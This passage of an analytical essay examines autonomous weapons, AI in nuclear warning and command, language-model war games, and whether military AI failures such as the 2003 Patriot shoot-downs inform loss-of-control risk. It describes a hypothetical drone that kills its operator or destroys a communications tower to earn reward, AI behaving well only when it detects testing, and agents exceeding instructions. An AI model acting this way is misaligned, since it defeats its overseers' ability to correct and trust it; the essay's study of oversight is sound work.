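weapons fired in round *n* = weapons fired at the start × *r*ⁿ.

If *r* is 1.5, the firing grows 58-fold over ten rounds. Those rounds take five minutes if each lasts 30 seconds, but ten hours if officers spend an hour approving each one, which gives two presidents time to telephone each other. If *r* is 0.8, the firing shrinks to about a tenth of its original size over ten rounds, however fast the machines are. Speed removes the time in which somebody could decide to respond less strongly, but it doesn't cause escalation by itself.

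It would help if both navies programmed their boats to respond weakly, but Aguirre explains why they might not. A commander wants to know exactly what an autonomous weapon will do, but an enemy who also knows can exploit it. For example, if drone boats always hold fire until the second hit, the enemy can hit them once without being fired on. Navies would therefore keep their rules secret and flexible, which would make a battle between their boats very hard to predict.

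Human crews can follow much vaguer instructions. Scharre gives the example of telling people that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. They may not know exactly what that means, but their commanders trust them to work it out. Scharre isn't sure that adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it safer.

Armies might remove people from the loop even if they would rather not. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how America should respond if its competitors adopted machines that made worse but faster decisions.

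The danger is worse in war than in a stock market because no authority can pause a battle or undo the sinking of a ship. An exchange can suspend trading for everyone, and after the flash crash the exchanges canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

Other differences are more reassuring. Missiles and ships have to cross physical distances, so Scharre expects an exchange of missiles to take hours and even a lightning invasion to take days. Weapons also run out, and someone has to decide whether to send more. Cyberspace is an exception because attacks there can take down infrastructure in seconds. Scharre expects people to give up direct control there much sooner than on land or at sea, where he thinks it may take 30 or 40 years.

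No flash war has happened, and navies have rarely switched their missile defenses to automatic during a conflict. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which was a related failure, but no opposing automated system was reacting to them. The most plausible flash war is probably a short battle that destroys some ships and then stops. The leaders of two nuclear powers would then have to decide how to respond, under great pressure but with more time than the automated systems had during the battle.

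### A false report about a Chinese ship

An accidental war could also start slowly, from faulty intelligence. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received a false intelligence report, prepared by an analyst with the help of AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces were preparing to intercept the ship, and Lillis and Cohen's account for CNN rests on four anonymous sources.

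Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and that one source believed it "almost started a war". That seems too strong, since the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people without leading to war. Boarding one ship would have caused a serious crisis, but probably a manageable one.

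Nobody has publicly explained how the analyst used AI or who caught the error. Keating calls it a textbook case of automation bias, which also affects people who review target lists, but that is hard to establish without knowing what the software produced. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the information came from.

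Humans were in the loop throughout. One wrote a false report, others acted on it, and someone eventually stopped the operation. A rule that only humans may order an attack would have made no difference.

### Petrov and the always/never dilemma

On the night of September 26, 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. In Scharre's account, Petrov had very little time. He knew the satellites behind the warning were new and might not work, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The operators of ground radars, which should have detected the missiles coming over the horizon, told him they saw nothing. Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50. The satellites had registered sunlight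 glinting off clouds as missile launches.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to retaliate. They might have had doubts too, so it is hard to know how close the world came to nuclear war.

A simple automatic system would have responded to five detected launches however its programmers had specified. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that today's language models might do better, because they may contain enough information about the stakes and nuclear strategy to assess such a case well. Scharre agreed that they might, but questioned how reliably. The 1983 case would be a poor test, because Petrov's story is famous and almost certainly in the models' training data.

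Petrov's problem is one half of what nuclear planners call the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, or an enemy might think it could attack safely, but they must never work without such an order. Safeguards against one failure tend to make the other more likely.

Suppose that one launch officer in 1,000 would fire without orders and one in 100 would refuse a valid order. Requiring two officers who decide independently, instead of one, cuts the chance of an unauthorized launch from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but raises the chance that a valid order fails from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Supporters of AI in nuclear command hope it can reduce both kinds of failure.

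### How AI enters nuclear command

Nuclear command consists of the sensors that detect an attack, the analysts who assess it, the leaders who decide how to respond and the communications links that carry their orders. AI could be involved in any of these without having the authority to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. China made its commitment jointly with the United States in November 2024.

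These pledges cover the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. They are also hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos but no country will let a rival examine its nuclear software. Scharre still thinks the pledges are worthwhile, because a country that considers automated launch unwise has no reason to copy a rival that adopts it.

Some governments may have a reason to automate nuclear threats. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automation can make these threats more credible because it reduces human control. That might appeal to a weak state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack.

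Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that the technology is arriving before the safeguards, and asks every nuclear-armed state to review its systems. Both accounts can be true, since a department as large as the Pentagon can add a lot of new software even in a low-priority area.

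### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

The most attractive use of AI is catching false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, so catching them could matter a great deal.

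Scharre would like a system designed only to give reasons to think an alarm is false. It might remind officers to check whether someone has loaded a training tape, the mistake that caused an American false alarm in 1979, or whether the missile is a scientific rocket, like the one from Norway that alarmed Russia in 1995.

A made-up example shows how much such tools might help. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and AI reduces this to once every 10,000 days. The chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000 in calm times and 1 in 1,000 during a severe crisis. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real.

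| | False alarm every 1,000 days | False alarm every 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1% | 9% |
| Severe crisis | 50% | 91% |

Even with the better system, most alarms on a calm day are false. The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, so whoever judges it has to understand the political situation as well as the sensor data. Agahi doubts that AI will have enough of this context.

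Officers would also be right to trust the better system more, and that creates a danger of its own:

expected accidental launches = number of false alarms × chance that leaders act on one.

If AI cut false alarms to a tenth as many, the danger of nuclear war would fall unless leaders became more than ten times as likely to act on each one. That is a wide margin, so AI that worked this well would probably make nuclear war less likely.

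Proving that it works this well is harder. Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime, but they have no records of a surprise nuclear attack to use for training or testing the software. They also have few records of severe crises, when missiles and submarines move in unusual ways and an error would matter most. Scharre is especially wary of systems that would estimate the probability of an attack. If a system gave a 70 percent chance, nobody could check the figure, and any explanation it provided might not reflect how it reached that figure.

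The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s. Its VRYAN system was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior officials. But the KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so they sent in bogus reports, a problem that better software would not have solved.

AI could also weaken a check that helped Petrov, who could compare the satellites with radars that worked independently. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence, according to Agahi. This could reveal connections that analysts would miss. But if officers see only the combined result, what looks like agreement among several sources could reflect a single software fault. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges,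 2026) points out that nuclear forces try to contain such failures by limiting what any one compromised part can reach. The same principle would favor keeping at least one warning system separate from the AI.

AI might also unsettle nuclear deterrence by helping a country find its enemy's nuclear weapons. Scharre considers a successful disarming strike extremely unlikely, because the attacker would have to locate almost every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment. An attacker who destroyed 95 percent of 300 warheads would still face 15. But a government that fears such a strike may still build more weapons or plan to launch at the first warning, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. Scharre thinks China is building up its nuclear arsenal partly because of fears about American technology.

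### Language models in war games

Officers who ask a language model for options during a crisis need to know what it tends to suggest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test of five ready-made models, published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Eight copies of a model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they did. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game about the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than human national security experts.

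Payne gave newer models a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. The opponent was not told.

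At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that a simulated accident escalated. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

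GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a time limit. Its win rate rose from zero in the open-ended games to 75 percent in those with a time limit. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, the results are a reason not to approve a model just because it showed restraint in one kind of test.

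Jensen and colleagues used a much simpler test. Eight models each read 76 short crisis scenarios and picked one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision, and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers, including answers to questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of the crisis answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. When advising North Korea, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Their answers were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers, so an officer who asked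 the same question twice might get very different recommendations.

Nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games but under 2 percent of answers partly because a game gives models many chances to use the weapons. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The design of the game probably explains much of the remaining difference. Payne's games rewarded winning, and some instructions included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. The models had no information beyond the text, and no real people would die if a model lost a city.

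Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so we can't tell whether experts would have been more restrained in the same games. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Neither study supports using language models to make nuclear decisions. The games show that a model's advice can change with a deadline or the name of a country, or when the same game is run again. That is a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis, whether or not the model escalates more than a general would.

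### Lives saved and lives risked

Autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives, which is one of the main arguments for them. Aguirre compares this benefit with the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that machines would save *N* soldiers who would otherwise die. A nuclear war would kill *M* people and has a probability *p*, which the machines raise by *d*. Then

expected deaths with soldiers = *N* + *p* × *M*

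expected deaths with machines = (*p* + *d*) × *M*.

The machines can be expected to cause more deaths than they prevent if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than the number of soldiers they save divided by the number of people the war would kill. If they save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, the threshold is 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000.

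Aguirre cites estimates that put the chance of nuclear war between great powers at 0.5 to 20 percent over the next few decades, and assumes that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 billion and 7 billion people. If autonomous weapons made such a war a tenth more likely, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million.

Bogosian thinks the lower ends of these ranges are closer to the truth, and he counts more lives saved by automation. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states when he wrote. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 people over 30 years. He accepts that a 10 percent rise in the risk of nuclear war would still outweigh this benefit, but he considers a rise that large too pessimistic an assumption.

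The table shows how big a relative increase in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out the lives saved, if such a war killed one billion people.

| Chance of nuclear war without the machines | 50,000 lives saved | 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.025% | 0.33% |

Autonomous weapons could make nuclear war a tenth more likely and still save lives overall, if we use Bogosian's figure for lives saved and the lowest estimate of the risk. In most of the other cases, a tiny increase in the risk is enough to make the weapons harmful overall.

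The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish whether *d* is positive. If clashes between machines are less likely to escalate, as Bogosian suggests, *d* could be negative, and the weapons would then save lives both by sparing soldiers and by making nuclear war less likely. A reduction of 0.005 percentage points would be worth as much as saving 50,000 soldiers. Aguirre's comparison therefore shows that the effect on nuclear war probably matters more than the effect on soldiers, whether *d* is positive or negative. Nobody can currently measure changes that small, and Bogosian is right that people have a poor record of predicting how new military technology will affect war.

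The calculation also treats all autonomous weapons alike. A drone that protects a ship from missiles and a swarm that patrols near a rival's nuclear submarines could have opposite effects on the risk of war.

### How far nuclear war is an existential risk

Most of the people who died in a large nuclear war would probably starve. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from any explosion. Even if the war killed seven billion people, the top of Aguirre's range, more than a billion would survive, which is more than were alive in 1800. They would have lost much of their industry and trade but would still have books, tools and people who knew how to use them.

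Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list nuclear war as a catastrophic risk, not an existential one. They cite a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez and conclude that a permanent collapse of civilization is possible but extremely unlikely. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives rough personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century: about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI.

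Autonomous weapons therefore probably add little existential risk directly by this route. Suppose they raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.05 percentage points, and one nuclear war in 100 leads to a permanent collapse. They would then add a 1 in 200,000 chance of an existential catastrophe. The added chance of nuclear war would be 100 times greater. If such a war killed a billion people, that added chance would amount to 500,000 expected deaths, so governments have ample reason to prevent a nuclear war even if humanity would recover from it.

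A war could also do lasting damage indirectly. Survivors might live under governments that never give up their emergency powers, or fight again with engineered diseases. Even a crisis that ended without a nuclear explosion could persuade the United States and China to rush more powerful AI into service. Founders Pledge lists this kind of competition among its strategic risks, and Kempkey and colleagues worry about something similar in smaller wars. The danger added by this competition would depend mainly on how hard the AI was to control.

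## Whether failures of military AI are evidence about loss of control

Nobody can yet study how people would lose control of an AI more capable than they are. But armed forces have used weapons that can fire by themselves for more than 40 years, and they have investigated some of these weapons' failures in detail. Those investigations would be valuable evidence of how that could happen if a missile battery that shoots down a friendly jet were a good proxy for an AI that escapes human control.

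### What a good proxy needs

In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. A large trial then found that two of these drugs did suppress them, but that patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

A proxy for loss of control should therefore meet three conditions. It should fail for the same reasons as the system it stands in for. Something measurable in the proxy should vary with the danger we care about. And remedies that work on the proxy should also work on that danger, which was not true of the heartbeats.

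A case can also be a good proxy for one kind of loss of control and a poor one for another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects the distinctions that researchers have drawn. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Either could happen suddenly or build up over years.

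### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defense system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorizes the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not the Patriot, which covers a lower and much more crowded part of the sky.

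Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains what went wrong. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery then sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted backup code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.

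The crew might still have recognized the aircraft as friendly with a wider view of the airspace, but their communications equipment was on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighboring battery. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

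Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people a chance to check a target again before firing. On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's own radar found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

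The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless rated the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots therefore shot down only roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but two of their 11 engagements, nearly a fifth, were against friendly aircraft.

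Peacetime tests would probably have missed a mistake this rare. If *p* is the chance of a shoot-down on each flight, then

chance that *n* test flights show no shoot-down = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 20,500, an army that sends 1,000 friendly aircraft past its batteries has a 95 percent chance of shooting none of them down. It would need about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one shoot-down. These figures are rough, since many of the 41,000 sorties probably never came near a Patriot.

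The Army had plenty of warning even without such tests. The encrypted identification system had done badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and the Army acknowledged in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

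### The *Vincennes* in 1988

The USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after its crew misread correct data from the ship's computer. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats on July 3, 1988, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane as it climbed slowly along a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew concluded that it was flying at fighter speed and descending toward them. The captain ordered two missiles launched when the plane was nine miles away, little more than a minute's flight.

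The display made this mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller console in the middle of a battle. Another sailor had reported a military identification signal, which probably came from a different aircraft at the airfield. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy's investigators blamed the operators, not Aegis. But the designers share responsibility, because their system relied on frightened people to make that comparison themselves.

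The first official account repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving between 9,000 and 7,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found it had been at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor. Investigators could correct the account because Aegis had recorded the flight.

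These cases seem to call for opposite remedies. After the Patriot shoot-downs, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. On the *Vincennes*, a rule barring the crew from firing while the computer showed the aircraft climbing might have saved 290 lives. "More human control" is therefore too simple a lesson to draw from military accidents, let alone to apply to advanced AI.

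### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack. In Hamilton's story, the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. Its trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

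News organizations around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story does illustrate a badly specified goal. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, and one that kills the operator and destroys every site earns 100. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan earns only 50, so obeying is better. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still earns 100. In general, silencing the operator pays whenever

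penalty for silencing the operator < number of forbidden sites × points per site.

The trainers would have to anticipate every way the system could silence the operator and penalize each one heavily enough. Their underlying mistake was to reward the system for destroying any site, when they wanted it to destroy only sites that a person had approved.

The story also assumes that the drone is allowed to attack if the operator doesn't respond. If it needed explicit approval for each site, killing the operator would not help it. But it could still earn more by misleading the operator into approving a strike, so requiring approval would prevent the violence in the story without correcting the drone's goal.

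The story has no value as evidence about AI, because whoever invented it chose the scoring, the drone's options and the ending. In a real simulation, the drone might never have learned that the operator's refusals lowered its score. To learn this, it would have to attack the operator by chance during training, or understand its situation well enough to work out the plan. There is no sign that the software in today's small drones could work out such a plan. The coin experiment that CNAS describes and the AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 are much better evidence, because someone observed them.

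### Comparing the failures

The table compares the military accidents with what researchers fear from advanced AI.

| Feature | Military accidents | Advanced AI beyond human control | Does the comparison help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in unfamiliar conditions | Rules or training that don't fit the battlefield | Training that doesn't fit the real world | Yes |
| Opacity | Crews can't see why the machine chose a target | Developers may not know either | Partly |
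| Speed | Seconds or minutes to intervene | Anything from seconds to years | Partly |
| Overtrust | A good record leads people to check less | The same | Yes |
| Gradual removal of people | Crews become monitors, then lose their skills | Staff hand over more and more work | Yes |
| Pressure from rivals | Fast missiles and competing armies | Competing companies and countries | Yes |
| Unintended goals | None in the Patriot or Aegis | Central to the danger | No |
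| Deception | None by the machine | The system might hide what it is doing | No |
| Resistance to correction | None by the machine | The system might prevent shutdown | No |

The Patriot's opacity is only partly comparable to a neural network's, because engineers wrote the Patriot's rules. After the Tornado shoot-down, investigators could identify the criteria the aircraft had met and recommend narrower ones, which may be impossible with a neural network.

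Time pressure matters less for AI agents than for air defense. A Patriot crew has about a minute to act, but an agent may work for hours, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its agents' intrusions. People had enough time to notice those intrusions but weren't looking where they would have seen them.

Chin and colleagues list four things people need to be in control. They must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the systems they rely on must also fit their own. The Tornado's crew died because the sensing failed and a minute was too short to correct the error. The Army could still change its goals, and the battery had no conflicting goal. The worst fears about advanced AI concern systems whose goals conflict with ours and that could stop us from changing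 them.

Deception also makes testing much less useful. The formula for the Patriot's test flights assumes that the chance of failure is the same in a test as in war. If an AI system behaves well whenever it detects a test, *p* is close to zero during testing, however high it is afterward, and running 61,000 tests would reveal no more than running ten.

We can check whether remedies carry over by comparing two studies that use the same method. McCarthy's 2013 MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, analyzed the Tornado shoot-down with STAMP. This method treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organization, which can happen even if no single part breaks. Barrett and colleagues apply STAMP to organizations that use AI.

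McCarthy recommended that an independent source check each aircraft's identification codes, that batteries look only for the kinds of missile they expect to face, and that crews learn to classify targets without the computer. He also wanted clear rules for batteries that are cut off from headquarters. These measures are all easy to adapt to AI agents. A company could have a separate system check what an agent does, give the agent only the access its task requires, keep staff who can do the work themselves, and stop the agent when its monitoring fails.

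These are good protections against passive loss of control. But McCarthy could assume that a transponder wouldn't try to fool the person testing it, and nobody can safely assume this about a deceptive AI. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework doesn't try to address alignment, and that it is an open question whether it would work for AI at least as capable as people.

### Dangerous through incompetence, then through competence

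Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons and general AI follow a similar path. Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. The military record fits the claim about early versions well. A Patriot computer classified interference as a missile, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a building it should have avoided.

But incompetence doesn't necessarily become less dangerous as the technology improves, because heavier use can outweigh a lower error rate, as it can with more accurate airstrikes. The Patriot followed this pattern to some extent, since its performance against missiles in 1991 encouraged the Army to rely on its automatic mode when many friendly aircraft were flying.

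The second half of the claim combines the danger that a competent weapon does exactly what a murderous user wants with the danger that a competent AI pursues something no user wants. We could learn about the first danger from military drones fairly soon, but their software is too narrow to be much evidence about the second. General AI agents are better evidence about that. The newest can take over a test network that earlier ones could not, so only the newest could do serious damage on such a network if they pursued the wrong goal.

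Aguirre is therefore roughly right about the order in which these dangers appear, but experience with the early danger may be poor preparation for the later one. Better target recognition would have saved the Tornado, but a similar gain in ability would make a misaligned agent more dangerous. An army that had spent decades making its weapons safer by making them more capable might expect the same approach to work on AI in general, which could be a disastrous mistake.

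### How an army gave up control

Military accidents are much stronger evidence about institutions than about machines. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to manage every step of the engagement. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shoot-downs. According to Hawley, the Army's pride in the system turned into complacency, and automatic operation became normal. The Army also cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

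Hawley warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, but his warning had no effect. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

The computer came to choose whom to kill through a series of steps, each taken for a sensible reason, and no general ever had to decide that it should. A person stayed at the console throughout, and officials could say that they were meeting the requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined that requirement, and in Hawley's experience it might mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. The general in charge of Army air defense described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that even good training can make people reliable at such work.

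The same thing could happen in a company that uses AI agents. The agents do well for months, managers assign fewer and less experienced people to check them, and those people gradually forget how to do the work. By the time an agent does something dangerous, nobody can recognize it. This could happen even if the agent isn't deceptive, but it would also make deception easier.

However, people regained control of the Patriot. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Patriot failures were therefore not the lasting loss of control that worries AI safety researchers.

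Regaining control was unusually easy. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so no one died because crews had to wait for permission to fire. Under heavy attack, waiting could have been fatal, and commanders might have gone back to automatic firing despite the risk. The batteries also had no way to resist the order. This case therefore suggests that institutions can correct themselves after a few deaths if the enemy gives them time and the machine doesn't interfere, but it is not evidence about whether they could do so if either condition is missing.

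The Patriot is also only one case, and people study it because it went wrong. Hawley points to nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control as places where organizations have stayed careful for decades in dangerous conditions. The Patriot case shows how an army can give up control without intending to, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Why military AI is still a misleading picture

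Films about AI usually show an armed machine turning on its makers, and Hamilton's story probably spread so quickly because it fits that plot. In the ways that matter for loss of control, an AI agent is more like the machine in those films than an armed drone is, although the drone looks much more like it. An agent can pursue a goal by many different routes, may be able to tell when someone is testing it, and might find a way to keep running.

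The resemblance can cause unjustified alarm, as when people treat a drone that flew into the wrong building as an early machine rebellion. It can also cause false reassurance. Drones like these can't form a plan to avoid being switched off, so the fact that they follow commands is no evidence about systems that can. Yet if thousands of autonomous drones make mistakes but follow commands, people may conclude that AI is easy to control.

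Scharre has seen people in national security reject serious scenarios because they sound like films. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalled that 15 years earlier these people had dismissed worries about drone swarms as the result of watching too many Terminator movies. They now take swarms seriously, but react in much the same way to the idea of an AI agent escaping from a laboratory and attacking the power grid.

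### Which military systems to study

Small attack drones are among the least informative systems for studying loss of control, although they get the most attention. Their software is narrow and constantly replaced, and each drone flies only once. The Patriot is much more informative because investigators have published so much about how people used it over two decades.

Failures of planning and targeting systems built on general AI models would be better evidence still. These systems include whatever comes of the Pentagon's Agent Network project, and Maven to the extent that it relies on language models. Their staff are under pressure to trust a model that can do many things. Scharre notes that people who see a machine do one task well tend to assume it will do a similar task equally well, and with a general model they have many chances to make that mistake.

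An army could measure how well its staff supervise such a system by planting errors in its recommendations, with safeguards to stop anyone from acting on them. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors in the first month and 50 of 100 a year later. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. If the planted errors were equally hard to spot both times, oversight has become much weaker, even if nobody changed a rule and no accident has happened. A good proxy should rest on this kind of measurement, and armies could publish the percentages without revealing any targets.

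Military cyber agents would probably come closest to the mechanism that worries AI safety researchers. They would pursue goals over many steps on networks their makers don't control, and a state might deliberately make them hard to recall. Scharre notes that once malware is loose, its makers' intentions can become irrelevant. Governments would keep these agents' failures secret, so for now outsiders can learn more from published tests of commercial models, such as those in which agents broke their testers' rules.

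Planted errors can reveal careless supervision, but they reveal little about whether reviewers would catch deception, because ordinary mistakes aren't tailored to fool them. In a harder test, a team of experts would write recommendations designed to get bad plans past the reviewers. If staff who catch 80 percent of ordinary errors catch only 10 percent of these plans, the army would know that its checks depend on the AI being honest.

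## Whether rules for autonomous weapons are practice for governing advanced AI

Rival governments may have to agree on limits if they want to keep advanced AI under control, and they have had very little practice. Their closest attempt is a treaty on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed in Geneva for more than ten years. Some people who worry mainly about advanced AI support those talks partly because they think governments that learn to limit drones will find it easier to limit something more dangerous later, even if drones themselves could never threaten humanity.

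### Why start with weapons

Aguirre makes this argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He thinks autonomous weapons and general AI create much the same political problem. Countries feel pressure to race, they work in secret, and their armed forces get involved. A country may lose by dropping out of such a race, but it may also lose by staying in if everyone ends up in more danger. Aguirre thinks this happened when the nuclear powers built far more warheads than deterrence required.

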